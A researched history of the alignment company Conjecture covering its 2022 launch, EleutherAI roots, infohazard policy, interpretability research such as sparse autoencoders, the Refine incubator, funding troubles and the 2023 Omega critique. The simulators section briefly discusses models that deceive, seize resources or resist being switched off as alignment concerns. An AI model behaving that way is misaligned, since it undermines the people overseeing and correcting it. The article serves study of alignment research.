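# Conjecture's 2022 launch post and what became of its plans

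## From EleutherAI to the launch post of April 2022

Conjecture was a for-profit company in London that set out to expand research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced it on 8 April 2022. In the launch post (Conjecture, 2022), the founders wrote that they leaned towards expecting powerful AI soon, and that it would probably grow out of the machine learning of the day. They named three directions of research: a new way of thinking about language models, tools for looking inside them, and a history of the alignment field. They planned to train and study leading models "without pushing the capabilities frontier", meaning without building AI more capable than the best existing systems. Venture capital would fund the company at first, and products would fund it later. The company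 would review all research internally before releasing any of it.

*Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), written by the company's staff, says that Conjecture formed in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. Critics of the company later dated its founding to late 2021.

### EleutherAI

Most of Conjecture's founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built language models (neural networks that learn to continue text) and gave them away. In 2020 OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but did not release the parameters. Leahy recalled in Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3* that, while stuck at home in the pandemic, he suggested on a chat server for machine-learning enthusiasts that it would be fun to build such a model themselves, and somebody replied, "This, but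 unironically." Leahy, Black and Leo Gao founded their own server to do so in July 2020, according to EleutherAI's history of itself.

Leahy provided the hardware, because he still had access to Google's specialised chips from an earlier attempt to reproduce GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. (Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group, had talked him out of releasing his version.) According to EleutherAI's FAQ, Gao led work on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and Black led the training. The group released two small GPT-Neo models in March 2021 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J that June. In early 2022 Black announced GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's largest model yet, with 20 billion parameters, still only about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, count each of these as the largest public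 English model of its type at the time of release.

Members of the group saw this as safety work. In a retrospective on their first year, they argued that outsiders cannot study the dangers of models that companies keep private, and that for-profit firms have reasons to play those dangers down. Nine months later, two of the group's three founders launched Conjecture, a for-profit firm.

Leahy explained that volunteers had taken the work about as far as they could. In a 2022 interview he compared running EleutherAI to herding very clever cats. People with day jobs did not want to come home and fix bugs or scrape data, so dull but necessary work often went undone. Phang and colleagues defend the volunteer model, but they also describe members drifting away from projects or delivering their part late or never. The idea of a company had come up early on, but Leahy set it aside until autumn 2021,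 when Nat Friedman, then chief executive of GitHub and later an investor, asked whether he had ever thought of starting one.

### The argument from short timelines

The founders based their research plans on a few beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They wrote that they "default to short timelines", meaning they assumed AGI would arrive within years rather than many decades. They also "generally" accepted the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger models, with more data and computation, will yield general intelligence without fundamentally new methods. Together, these beliefs make it likely that the first AGI will run on neural networks like those of the early 2020s, since there would be neither time nor need to develop a different kind of machine. If so, researchers can start working on the alignment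 of AGI by experimenting on existing networks. Work based on this assumption is called prosaic alignment.

The last step rests on a stronger assumption than the others, which is that today's models resemble the later, dangerous ones in the respects that matter. Small models may not. Leahy's answer was to train large models in-house. He wrote that some of the properties he wanted to study might appear only in models close to the best in existence, and that other companies kept most of those private. In the interview he recalled that when he was at EleutherAI, alignment researchers told him GPT-2 was enough and asked him to name three experiments that required anything bigger. He thought they had missed the point, because most of what he knew came from building models and staring at them. Training large models makes the promise about the capabilities frontier harder to keep, because a company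 that needs near-frontier models for its research has to train more capable ones as the frontier advances.

The post gives no date or probability for AGI. In the interview, Leahy said that no alignment organisation was acting as though AGI might be five years away, and that even a 30% chance of this was enough to act on, because nobody had begun much of the work that would be needed. This claim is weaker than "AGI is near" and easier to defend, because it could still be right if AGI takes 15 years, provided 30% was a reasonable estimate when he gave it.

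In January 2023, he gave a fuller set of probabilities for the arrival of AGI on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets*: 30% within four or five years, 50% by 2030 or 2035, 99% by 2100, and 1% that it already existed and nobody had noticed. He called this his "joke timeline", and it came less from calculation than from repeatedly naming something AI could not do and then watching AI do it. He reasoned that someone who expects more such surprises should change their mind at once, and around 2019 he did. He thought that two to five insights were still missing, each about as hard as the invention of the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. He would not say what they were, for fear of helping someone to build AGI, so listeners could not check the estimate.

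The numbers also depend on what Leahy meant by AGI. On the Future of Life Institute podcast he used a strict test, which was that an AGI given the protein folding problem would invent AlphaFold, the specialised program DeepMind had used to solve it. He sometimes used a looser definition, a system that can learn any task to human level with reasonable effort, and he was willing to argue that GPT-3 already met it.

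### A separate organisation

Conjecture planned to combine three kinds of work. Conceptual researchers would use argument and definition to study questions such as deception (a model behaving well only while that serves some other goal) and inner alignment (whether a model ends up with the goal that its training rewarded). Experimenters would work directly on models. The third group would be researchers Conjecture didn't employ. Adam Shimi, until then an independent researcher, would host those with outside funding and run an incubator for new ones.

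The day after the launch, Shimi opened a weekend of public questions with the post *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022). He wrote that he would choose people for the incubator by their initiative and their interest in neglected evidence. He thought experience in alignment could help, but could also stop people from exploring unusual ideas. Leahy, who answered nearly everything else, said that in five years he wanted to be able to turn a billion dollars into many teams of three to ten people, all pursuing different approaches in parallel. Nobody knew which approach would work, so he wanted to try many, preferably ones that would not all fail for the same reason.

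The founders felt closest to Redwood Research, a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that also concentrated on prosaic alignment. Like Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, they believed in the scaling hypothesis and were interested in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. They planned to emphasise conceptual work more than Anthropic did. When pressed on how Conjecture differed from Redwood, Leahy said that its agenda was riskier and more varied, and that Conjecture would train its own models, whereas he believed Redwood used public ones. Some of those public models had come from EleutherAI.

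In the session that adamShimi had opened, the AI researcher Ethan Perez asked Leahy why the founders did not join an existing laboratory with a safety team. Large models take a great deal of time and money to develop, and these laboratories already had the equipment. Perez added that splitting the field into many organisations makes communication harder, especially if one of them keeps its work private. Leahy replied that the founders' agenda was too different from those of existing groups for them to join without compromise. They could not go to another laboratory with a new theory of GPT and ask for a team. Training their own models would let them control their experiments, for instance by testing whether an alignment technique still works as a model grows, and after their experience at EleutherAI they did not expect the training to take too much of their time. He had less of an answer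 on communication, writing only that the founders wanted close contact with other groups and had begun to approach them.

### Non-disclosure by default

In the post, Conjecture promised to publish regularly on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, under a policy of "non-disclosure-by-default". It would first review all work internally for infohazards, which are true information whose spread could cause harm, here mainly ideas that would speed up AI progress. Several readers immediately asked how this policy fitted with EleutherAI, where almost every conversation was public.

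Leahy replied in the comments under the post that EleutherAI had never believed in publishing everything. He said it considered each release individually and would not have released a model larger than any yet built. It had released its GPT models because, in his view, the danger lay in people knowing that such models were possible, and the GPT-3 paper had already made that known. He later said that EleutherAI had also found at least two ways of making models more capable before anyone else and had kept quiet about them. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning first.

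He first argued for the new policy on the grounds that staff could keep a result private for a month and still publish it later, but could not take it back once it was out. He added that this kind of research was almost certain to turn up dangerous ideas. Much of what limits a model's usefulness is its failure to do what people want, so correcting that failure for safety also makes the model a stronger product. He still expected to publish much of the company's interpretability work, and perhaps nearly all of it.

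Phang and colleagues concede the weakness Leahy had in mind: EleutherAI's members could think hard before a major release, but they could not apply the same care to every discussion on an open server. Conjecture therefore departed less from EleutherAI's practice on finished models than on everyday discussion.

Within days, secrecy limited what Conjecture told its readers. In the question session that adamShimi opened, a reader asked whether interpretability tools for current models would still work on more general systems. Leahy said yes, but would not explain why until his reasons had passed internal review. Another reader later asked how the review had turned out and got no answer in the thread.

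### The infohazard policy of July 2022

Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* on 29 July 2022. The policy applies only to information that could speed up the development of AGI, not to information that might merely embarrass the company. It covers code or theory that makes networks train faster. It also covers the fact that Conjecture is interested in a particular published training method, since the company's interest might draw other people's attention to it.

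The rules rest on a simple calculation. If each person independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, then *n* people all keep it with probability *pⁿ*. For 30 people, that is 74% when *p* is 99%, 21% when it is 95%, and 4% when it is 90%. With five people and *p* at 95%, it is 77%. The values of *p* are illustrative, but the results show why the founders did not want to tell the whole company everything.

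When a project begins, its leader meets an "infohazard coordinator" to review what the project covers, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and who needs to know. They then assign the project one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list, who may include outsiders | All members of the project and the coordinator agree to make it private |
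| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture and Redwood | All members agree, and a strong majority of trusted outside researchers approves |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing further; staff assume that they cannot take it back |

Any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Anyone may ask for secrecy, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. Each secret or private project gets an access document, which lists the people or groups who know about it and any details they may share more widely. To add someone to a secret, a member asks the project leader and then tells everyone on the list, any of whom can object. The coordinator settles disputes and holds a veto. Staff discuss such projects aloud where they can and put little in writing. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a founder, loses their job, but the policy is lenient about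 honest mistakes.

Leahy was the coordinator, with Alfour, Black and Shimi next in line. He could see every secret and private project, and he decided whether a leak had been deliberate, unless he was the suspect, in which case Alfour would decide. One reader warned that having a single busy person in this position would slow every project that had to wait for him. Another noted that, under the unanimity rule, the more people know a secret, the harder it becomes to relax the secrecy, even though the secret is also more likely to leak.

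Conjecture had another reason for publishing the rules, which bears on Perez's worry about communication. Two organisations with similar policies could speak more freely because each would know whom the other might tell. This required other organisations to adopt such policies. Conjecture later told its critics that many had praised the idea but none had publicly committed to anything similar.

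## The three research directions and their results, 2022 to early 2023

### Language models as simulators

Conjecture's founders wanted a better way to think about large language models. They proposed treating a model like GPT-3 as a simulator of many text processes rather than as an agent with its own goal. A Conjecture researcher writing as janus developed the idea in "Simulators", a long essay published in September 2022.

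The idea starts from how these models produce text. The network takes the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A simple program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end, and the process repeats with the longer text.

janus called the network the simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. For example, the speaker of the prompt "I've checked the back door twice" could be a nervous householder or a burglar. Suppose the network gives "It's" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "Nobody" 0.4. If the program draws "It's", the text might continue "It's locked, go back to sleep", and from then on the householder is speaking. If it draws "Nobody", the text might continue "Nobody is home, bring the van", and the speaker is the burglar. The network is the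 same in both cases. The burglar has a goal, but it does not follow that the network shares it. janus compared the network to the laws of physics, since a student's failure in an exam isn't treated as a failure of physics.

Earlier writers on alignment had mostly discussed agents, which pursue a goal unaided; genies, which carry out orders; and oracles, which answer questions. As the blogger Scott Alexander explained in *Janus Simulators*, janus thought GPT was none of these. It can play any of these parts if prompted to, but its training only rewards predicting human text, including the mistakes and lies in it.

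This distinction means alignment researchers have to ask which simulacra people should call up and how to control them. They also have to ask whether the network itself has picked up some goal beyond prediction. The distinction affects testing too, because a wrong answer shows only that one simulacrum failed, and a different prompt might get the right answer from the same network. janus also thought that a pure predictor had less reason than an agent to seize resources or resist being switched off. During training the network predicts text that already exists, so it gains nothing by making the world easier to predict.

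The essay had no experiment to test these claims. janus left open whether real networks stay as indifferent as the theory suggests, and what further training does to them. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* challenges the point about training. It argues, also without measurements, that training can reward outputs that change the world. Suppose a model produces a good explanation of a formula, and people who read it in ChatGPT repeat it in papers and blogs. The next model trains on those papers and blogs, which reinforces whatever computation produced the explanation.

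A later reviewer on the forum LessWrong objected to the word "simulator", using the example of a hash, a string that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into it. If a web page shows a hash followed by the original text, the writer must have started with the text. A model reading from left to right sees the hash first, so replaying the writer's steps in order cannot help it predict the text. This is a good objection to the idea that the network works internally by running a simulation, but it does not affect the distinction between the network and its characters, which is the more useful part of the essay.

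In November 2022, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) gave the company's own view in *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work*. They wrote that the essay was popular and had probably sharpened some readers' intuitions, but that experienced researchers who already had their own understanding of GPT did not find it helpful. They also thought the company had spent too many months on a single main output.

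### Polysemantic neurons and the polytope lens

The founders wanted interpretability methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters. Their examples in the launch post included finding and editing the facts stored in a model, training a language model to label the neurons of a network, and studying how models learn from examples in a prompt.

Labelling neurons only works well if each neuron has one meaning, and many have several. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both dog noses and metal poles, and a neuron in GPT-2 that responded to commas in lists, words like "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

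The usual explanation is that a network has more features to represent (things it can detect, such as a car wheel) than it has neurons. It therefore spreads each feature over several neurons, as a direction in the space of all their activations, an arrangement called superposition. Because there are more directions than neurons, they cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another. Networks limit this interference with neurons that stay inactive until their input passes a threshold. For example, if one neuron responds to cat ears and car wheels, and another to dog noses and car wheels, a later neuron can detect cars by activating only when both are active.

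Black and colleagues thought that directions alone were an incomplete description, and they wanted one that would also account for the thresholds. When they multiplied all the activations caused by a picture of a cougar by the same number, the direction stayed the same but the classifier's answer changed to cheetah.

The commonest threshold unit, a ReLU, outputs max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Consider a tiny network with one input and two such units:

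*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*) + max(0, *x* − 1)

Below 0, both units are off and *f*(*x*) = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on, and *f*(*x*) = *x*. Above 1, both are on, and *f*(*x*) = 2*x* − 1. The network's graph is a straight line within each interval, and a list of which units are on (00, 10 or 11) identifies the interval. With thousands of inputs, the intervals become many-sided regions called polytopes. Inside each polytope, the network computes a single affine map, *Wx* + *b*, with a matrix *W* and vector *b* specific to that polytope. Crossing a boundary usually switches a single unit, so neighbouring polytopes tend to have similar maps. Black and colleagues proposed that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes.

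They first predicted that small regions would have a single meaning even where neurons had several. When they grouped nearby activations, most groups did have one meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Grouping the on-off lists worked too. But most of the 64 directions they extracted from a layer of GPT-2 with a standard method also had a single meaning. This weakens the case for polytopes, since that method doesn't use them.

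They also expected boundaries to be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They found this in a trained classifier but not in an untrained one. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it was larger in layers closer to the output. Their last prediction, that the classifier's answer would change where boundaries were dense, was only partly correct. As they scaled up an activation, the answer often changed in regions with few boundaries.

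A commenter on the forum version of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* pointed out that any ReLU network works on polytopes, even one with random weights, so the important question was whether polytopes made a network easier to interpret. Lee Sharkey, who led the work with Black, replied to a related question that meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes could coexist. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the extra complexity was worth it, because a network has exponentially many polytopes. Two months later, Leahy and colleagues called the method's current practical use "negligible" and said the team had spent too long polishing the paper.

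### Sparse autoencoders

In December 2022 the team went back to studying directions, now with a method for finding them. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, assumed that a layer's activations are a weighted sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* gives an example: a model might write "prince" because its activations were 2 × royal + 0.5 × male + 3 × young. Researchers can measure the sum and have to work out the features from it.

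A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to do this. Given a vector *x* of *h* activations, it computes *J* coefficients, *c* = ReLU(*Wₑx* + *bₑ*), and then rebuilds the activations as *Dc*. Each column of the matrix *D* is a learned feature. *J* can be larger than *h*, which allows for more features than neurons. Training minimises this loss:

*L* = (1/*h*) ‖*x* − *Dc*‖² + (*α*/*J*) Σ|*cⱼ*|

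The first term is the error in rebuilding *x*. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the coefficients to zero, and *α* sets its strength.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested whether the autoencoder learned the right features by making synthetic data from features they already knew. Each data point combined about five of 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. For each true feature, they found the most similar learned one, and they averaged these similarities. With *α* between about 0.03 and 0.3, the autoencoder recovered nearly all the features. It still did so with up to eight times as many learned features as true ones, though larger dictionaries needed a larger penalty. A low rebuilding error did not show that the features were right, because too small a penalty gave a low error but the wrong features.

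They then tried the method on a 31-million-parameter language model they had trained themselves. Its true features were unknown, so they relied on indirect signs that had worked on the synthetic data. One was that autoencoders of different sizes should learn the same features, but on the language model the similarity between learned features never went above about 0.4, where 1 would mean identical. Another was that an autoencoder with more features than it needed should leave some unused, but this did not happen even with 102,400 features. The team took this as very weak evidence that a model with an internal width of 256 might hold over 100,000 features. If so, analysing the largest models could cost more than training them.

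Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure, because many readers took it too seriously, and suspected that the team had not trained the autoencoders for long enough. In early 2023 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried again on a much smaller model, and *Minor sparse coding update* reports that the real and synthetic results looked much more alike this time. According to *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, the layer they studied had 64 neurons and between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label, including one that responded to the full stop after "Mr".

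Others soon confirmed the result on synthetic data. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication from June 2023, included public code because Conjecture's code was proprietary. Later that year, a team at Anthropic and a team supervised by Sharkey applied the method to language models. Sharkey's team published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Sharkey estimated that the Conjecture report had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. This modest estimate seems right, because an Anthropic researcher had commented under the report that Anthropic was already working on something very similar.

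OpenAI researchers scaled the method to GPT-4, training an autoencoder with 16 million learned features for *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It has been harder to show that the learned features are the ones the network uses. One known flaw is that the penalty makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate how active a feature is. For example, if the true coefficient is 2 and the loss is (2 − *c*)² + *c*, the loss is lowest when *c* is 1.5. Sharkey also suspected that the autoencoder splits features too finely, and noted that the method does not explain how features interact.

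Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, wrote that success was hard to measure because nobody knew the true features of a real model. They proposed comparing autoencoders with features computed from concepts researchers chose in advance. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) returns to synthetic data, which the Conjecture team had used, and reproduces several autoencoder failures seen in language models. It also reports that one newer type of autoencoder rebuilds activations better by exploiting noise, without learning the true features.

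The founders' idea of having language models label neurons also caught on, though other groups did most of the work. In 2023 OpenAI developed a method in which one model describes what a neuron responds to, and a score measures how well the description predicts the neuron's activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used these scores to show that its features were easier to interpret than neurons. But *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality scores for trained networks and networks with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so a good score alone doesn't show that a feature reflects something the network learned.

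### The history of alignment, and Refine

The founders also planned to study the history and philosophy of alignment research. They wanted to map the field's approaches, translate between them and revive ideas that people had abandoned too soon. Adam Shimi led a team that wrote about why alignment is hard and why it needs many different approaches. Leahy and colleagues praised the team for taking on questions that few others asked, but concluded that it had mostly described the hard problem without making much progress on it.

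Shimi put the case for variety into practice with Refine, an incubator that ran from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. It aimed to produce researchers with their own agendas, radically different from established ones. The five participants spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and the foundations of alignment, then ten weeks developing ideas, writing them up and getting feedback. They had a generalist mentor, Shimi, so that they would not simply adopt a specialist's agenda.

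In *What I Learned Running Refine*, published on 24 November 2022, Shimi scored the programme zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing work. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first.

Shimi blamed the design, because he had advertised on websites and chat groups for people already interested in AI risk and so was never going to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Most participants did well on the traits he thought an independent researcher needed, such as coming up with ideas or coping with the strain of working alone, but each had at least one to improve. He also wished he had begun with a survey of the field and exercises in finding flaws in existing models of alignment.

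By then Shimi doubted Refine's goal, because training people to find new directions left the hardest question, what needs doing, to someone else. He had his own plan for tackling that question and thought other programmes were better at training, so he decided not to run Refine again.

Shimi judged Refine harshly for such a small trial. Even if one newcomer in ten could produce a radically new agenda, a group of five would include no such person 59% of the time. The participants wrote about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. Refine worked as training, but there is no sign that it gave alignment research the variety he wanted.

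### The retrospective of November 2022

The company's retrospective, published a day before Shimi's account, was just as severe. Leahy and colleagues wrote that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They had found no new method that made networks easier to interpret, and had not solved any part of the problem of giving an AI system the right goals. They had built good infrastructure for running and studying large models, but counted this only as a means to an end. They held themselves to a high standard because, on their short timelines, they needed to move much faster than ordinary science does.

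Conjecture thought it had worked too slowly. Its teams had spent months on single projects when short experiments would have taught them more. They had polished their work partly to impress funders and partly for fear of embarrassing themselves. Conjecture decided to work in short cycles, to publish rougher results except where its infohazard policy forbade publication, and to concentrate on one unified agenda. It still believed in trying many approaches, as it had at the launch, but said it lacked the resources to do so.

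Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, broadly agreed with the verdict. He did not think Conjecture had yet done anything that addressed the core of alignment, but he liked the candour and strongly supported publishing sooner. He thought a company was well placed to do so, because most of its staff did not need polished papers for an academic career.

Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, was glad that the founders distinguished producing work they liked from making progress on alignment. He had expected worse, and put the company at about the 88th percentile of the outcomes he had imagined. He was more critical of its efforts to bring AI organisations together, which he thought put friendliness ahead of honest criticism. He argued that if Conjecture believed another laboratory was endangering the world, it should not stop saying so for the sake of cooperation. Nanda disagreed with this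 as a general rule. He thought complete frankness could make cooperation impossible, citing an animal advocate who works with chicken farmers to reduce factory farming.

Another reader, Alex Flint, questioned the new pace. He wrote that progress in alignment had usually come from people who thought about a problem for a long time, and he asked how the company chose what to do in a two-week sprint. The sparse autoencoder report, an early product of the new approach, appeared the following month with unfinished language-model results. Sharkey later argued that two other teams' use of the report had partly vindicated the decision to publish quickly.

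## The dispute over profit, products and founder control, 2022 to 2023

Conjecture needed money to keep trying new research, and readers began arguing about where that money should come from as soon as the company launched.

### The case for a company

The founders wrote in the launch post that a for-profit company with products on the market best suited their goals, of the options they had considered. They argued that it could raise money quickly and still leave researchers free to follow their own ideas. If it appealed to many investors, it could choose those who supported its mission, and it could offer some security to researchers whose ideas might take years to develop.

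They named seven backers: Nat Friedman; Daniel Gross, an investor who had co-founded a start-up accelerator; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Tezos; Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

The founders had not yet chosen a product. They might sell access to useful models, interpretability tools or a complete piece of software. They did not think they had to push the capabilities frontier to make a profit. They promised to ask many alignment researchers about a product's risks before releasing it, but did not give those researchers the power to stop a release.

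### Objections in April 2022

In the question session that adamShimi opened on 9 April, a reader called Ofer pointed out that Conjecture's website described it as an AGI company, yet also promised to avoid dangerous race dynamics, in which competition pushes AI developers to move faster and take less care. Ofer asked how Conjecture would avoid making these dynamics worse, and how it would prove to companies pursuing AGI that it was not competing with them. Even if a well-funded group training large models has good intentions, rivals may speed up in case it is a serious competitor.

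Leahy replied that the website was "overzealous" and that the company would change it. He wrote that Conjecture took AGI seriously but did not aim to bring it closer. He conceded that he knew of no reliable way to signal this, beyond promising it in public and keeping the promise where outsiders could observe it. The company's non-disclosure policy would greatly limit what outsiders could observe.

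Ofer also asked whether the AI safety community approved of the company. Leahy said he had discussed the company with many researchers and funders for nearly a year. Many had reacted well at first, especially to the interpretability plans, but some had worried about the for-profit status and the founders' history with EleutherAI. He saw approval as only a useful signal, because he thought a group that worked only on ideas everyone liked would add nothing new.

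Ethan Perez, who had asked why the founders did not join an existing laboratory, also asked why they wanted products at all. He said that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, seemed to have plenty of money, including FTX's. He also said that products take a lot of work to build and maintain, and that profitable ones are especially likely to speed up a race.

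Leahy answered that established donors gave small and medium grants, while he had wanted at least $10 million as soon as possible for an unproven team with unusual ideas. He had found that donors set more hurdles and conditions than Silicon Valley investors. FTX's charitable fund had not existed when Conjecture was starting out. He wrote that the founders might well have chosen differently if timelines had been longer and investors stricter, and that the plan would change if donors offered $200 million a year for alignment work. No donor was likely to offer such a new company that much, but the answer suggests that Leahy saw products as a way to pay for research.

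Leahy said that a largely separate team would build subscription software on top of the company's models, so researchers would lose little time to it. But when Perez asked how Conjecture differed from Redwood, Leahy gave products as one of his reasons for training models close to the best in existence. Even if a separate team protected the researchers' time, its products would still give the company a commercial reason to keep its models close to the best.

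Leahy also denied that making a profit had to contribute to an AI race. He thought existing models were capable enough for companies to build an almost unlimited number of products on them. Conjecture would compete on how quickly it could test product ideas, and many other companies could do the same without interfering with one another. This assumes customers will keep paying for a product built on an older model after a competitor offers the same product built on a better one.

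### Founder control

The founders' main safeguard against pressure from investors was to keep control of the company. Leahy wrote in the comments under the launch post that the board had one seat, which he held, and that he would have a triple vote if the board grew. Together the founders had a supermajority of the voting shares. They meant to keep control of both the board and the shareholder vote indefinitely, even if the company went public, and said they had told their investors so. A reader asked whether shareholders could sue if Conjecture acted against their financial interests, but Leahy did not address this in his reply.

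Under these terms, investors who wanted a frontier model could neither outvote the founders nor replace Leahy if the founders refused. The terms offer no protection if the founders themselves change their minds. They are also of limited use when money runs low, because founders who control every vote still cannot make anyone invest again, and investors can ask for a change of plan as a condition of further funding.

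A reader called Chinese Room raised the second of these dangers in the session that adamShimi opened, asking what would keep Conjecture acting in humanity's interest if it were the first to build an aligned AGI. Leahy said this would be a wonderful problem to have, because almost any person with an aligned AGI would be better than anyone with a misaligned one. He said that people have no reliable way to guarantee their good conduct to one another, and that most attempts are "security theater". He said he would bind himself irreversibly and in public if he could. Instead he pointed to his record and pledged to remain in control. Chinese Room trusted Leahy as he was in 2022 but was less sure about trusting him with that power decades later. Ofer asked whether Leahy could hand control to a person of his choice. Leahy did not answer either of these comments in the thread.

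Leahy was right that no arrangement can guarantee good conduct, but some make a change of course harder than others. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 with a structure that splits up the powers Conjecture's founders kept together. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a holding company owned by the seven co-founders has a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%. But a separate trust, whose trustees include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, elects a majority of the board. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days, and if most of them cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. Both companies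 denied investors control, but Anthropic's founders have to deal with one another and with a board they mostly did not choose, while Leahy was Conjecture's only board member in 2022.

### Money and products, 2022 to 2023

Two anonymous critics, writing as Omega (2023), estimated in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* that Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. Leahy had told Perez he wanted about that much. To grow further, the founders then turned to the kind of donor he had described as slow and demanding. In their November 2022 retrospective, Leahy and colleagues wrote that they had prioritized established alignment funders, and that doing so had taken far longer than expected and used up senior staff's time.

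FTX was central to this effort. In August 2022, Conjecture discussed its plans with the team of the FTX Future Fund and about 15 of its regrantors, people the fund had authorised to give away its money. Omega wrote that Conjecture sought a large investment round from backers sympathetic to effective altruism, but that the round largely failed and the backers who did contribute offered much less than it asked for. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

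Twelve days later, Leahy and colleagues referred to the collapse only as "recent events". They wrote that even without it, alignment funding was too scarce to support ambitious plans, and that they should have built products earlier and focused more on venture capital. Perez's point that donor money was abundant had stayed true for only seven months. Leahy's original preference for investors now looked wiser than what the company had done. But having investors had not made the company fully independent of FTX, since Bankman-Fried was one of them.

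By then the company had begun to build a product team and was setting up Lemma Labs, a product arm with its own brand. The team planned to make many demos quickly and test them on an outside community to see which ones people liked. Leahy and colleagues repeated that they would not build models beyond the state of the art for these products, and said the work would use the company's infrastructure without taking resources from research.

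In early 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, a speech-to-text tool. Omega found it easy to use but apparently no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed comparison. Several companies already sold similar tools. Omega saw no commercial success yet, but the product was only months old, so this proves little. They estimated that about a third of Conjecture's staff were working on products. If so, products were using much of the company's capacity, even if no researcher had switched to building them.

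Omega counted at least 22 Conjecture staff from LinkedIn profiles. If that number stayed the same and each cost $200,000 a year including overheads, staff would cost $4.4 million a year. By this rough calculation, $10 million would last about 2.3 years with no income, or about 1.6 years if computing cost another $2 million a year. The real figure would be somewhat longer, because the company had fewer staff at first. To cover the $4.4 million with a subscription at an assumed $20 a month, Conjecture would need more than 18,000 paying customers. Even under founder control, it would have to find either those customers or new investors within a few years.

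### The critique of June 2023

The two people writing as Omega posted their critique on 12 June 2023. It was the second in a series on AI safety organisations with more than $10 million a year in funding. One was a technical AI safety researcher with over four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers, and they warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

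Omega began with the research, writing that most of it was weak compared with an average machine-learning conference paper and that all of it together would at best meet the lower standard of a workshop. They thought the posts left assumptions unstated, relied on selected evidence and did not say how confident the writers were. They found "Simulators" helpful to newcomers but thought it mostly put into words what other researchers already believed. The founders had complained of too much polish, but Omega found many of the posts hard to follow. They were more impressed by Redwood, which had a similar budget and also hired mostly people without research experience. They advised Conjecture to stop hiring junior staff until it had a direction worth expanding.

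On governance, they described Conjecture as an ordinary start-up in which the founders held most of the votes and venture capitalists owned around a third of the company. They considered this worse than OpenAI's structure, in which a nonprofit then controlled the company and investors' profits were capped. They suggested that the founders' votes should pass to a board of outsiders after a trigger, such as signs that AGI was near or a certain level of investment. The founders would keep their financial stake. Unlike Leahy's pledge, this arrangement would still work if he changed his mind.

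Omega also worried that the infohazard policy could keep staff from knowing whether the company was adding to the risk from AI, since only Leahy could see every project. Staff who do know can protest or leave, as Google employees did over Project Maven, a military contract from which Google then withdrew. The policy had no legal force, and Omega believed that Leahy or a majority of the owners could cancel it.

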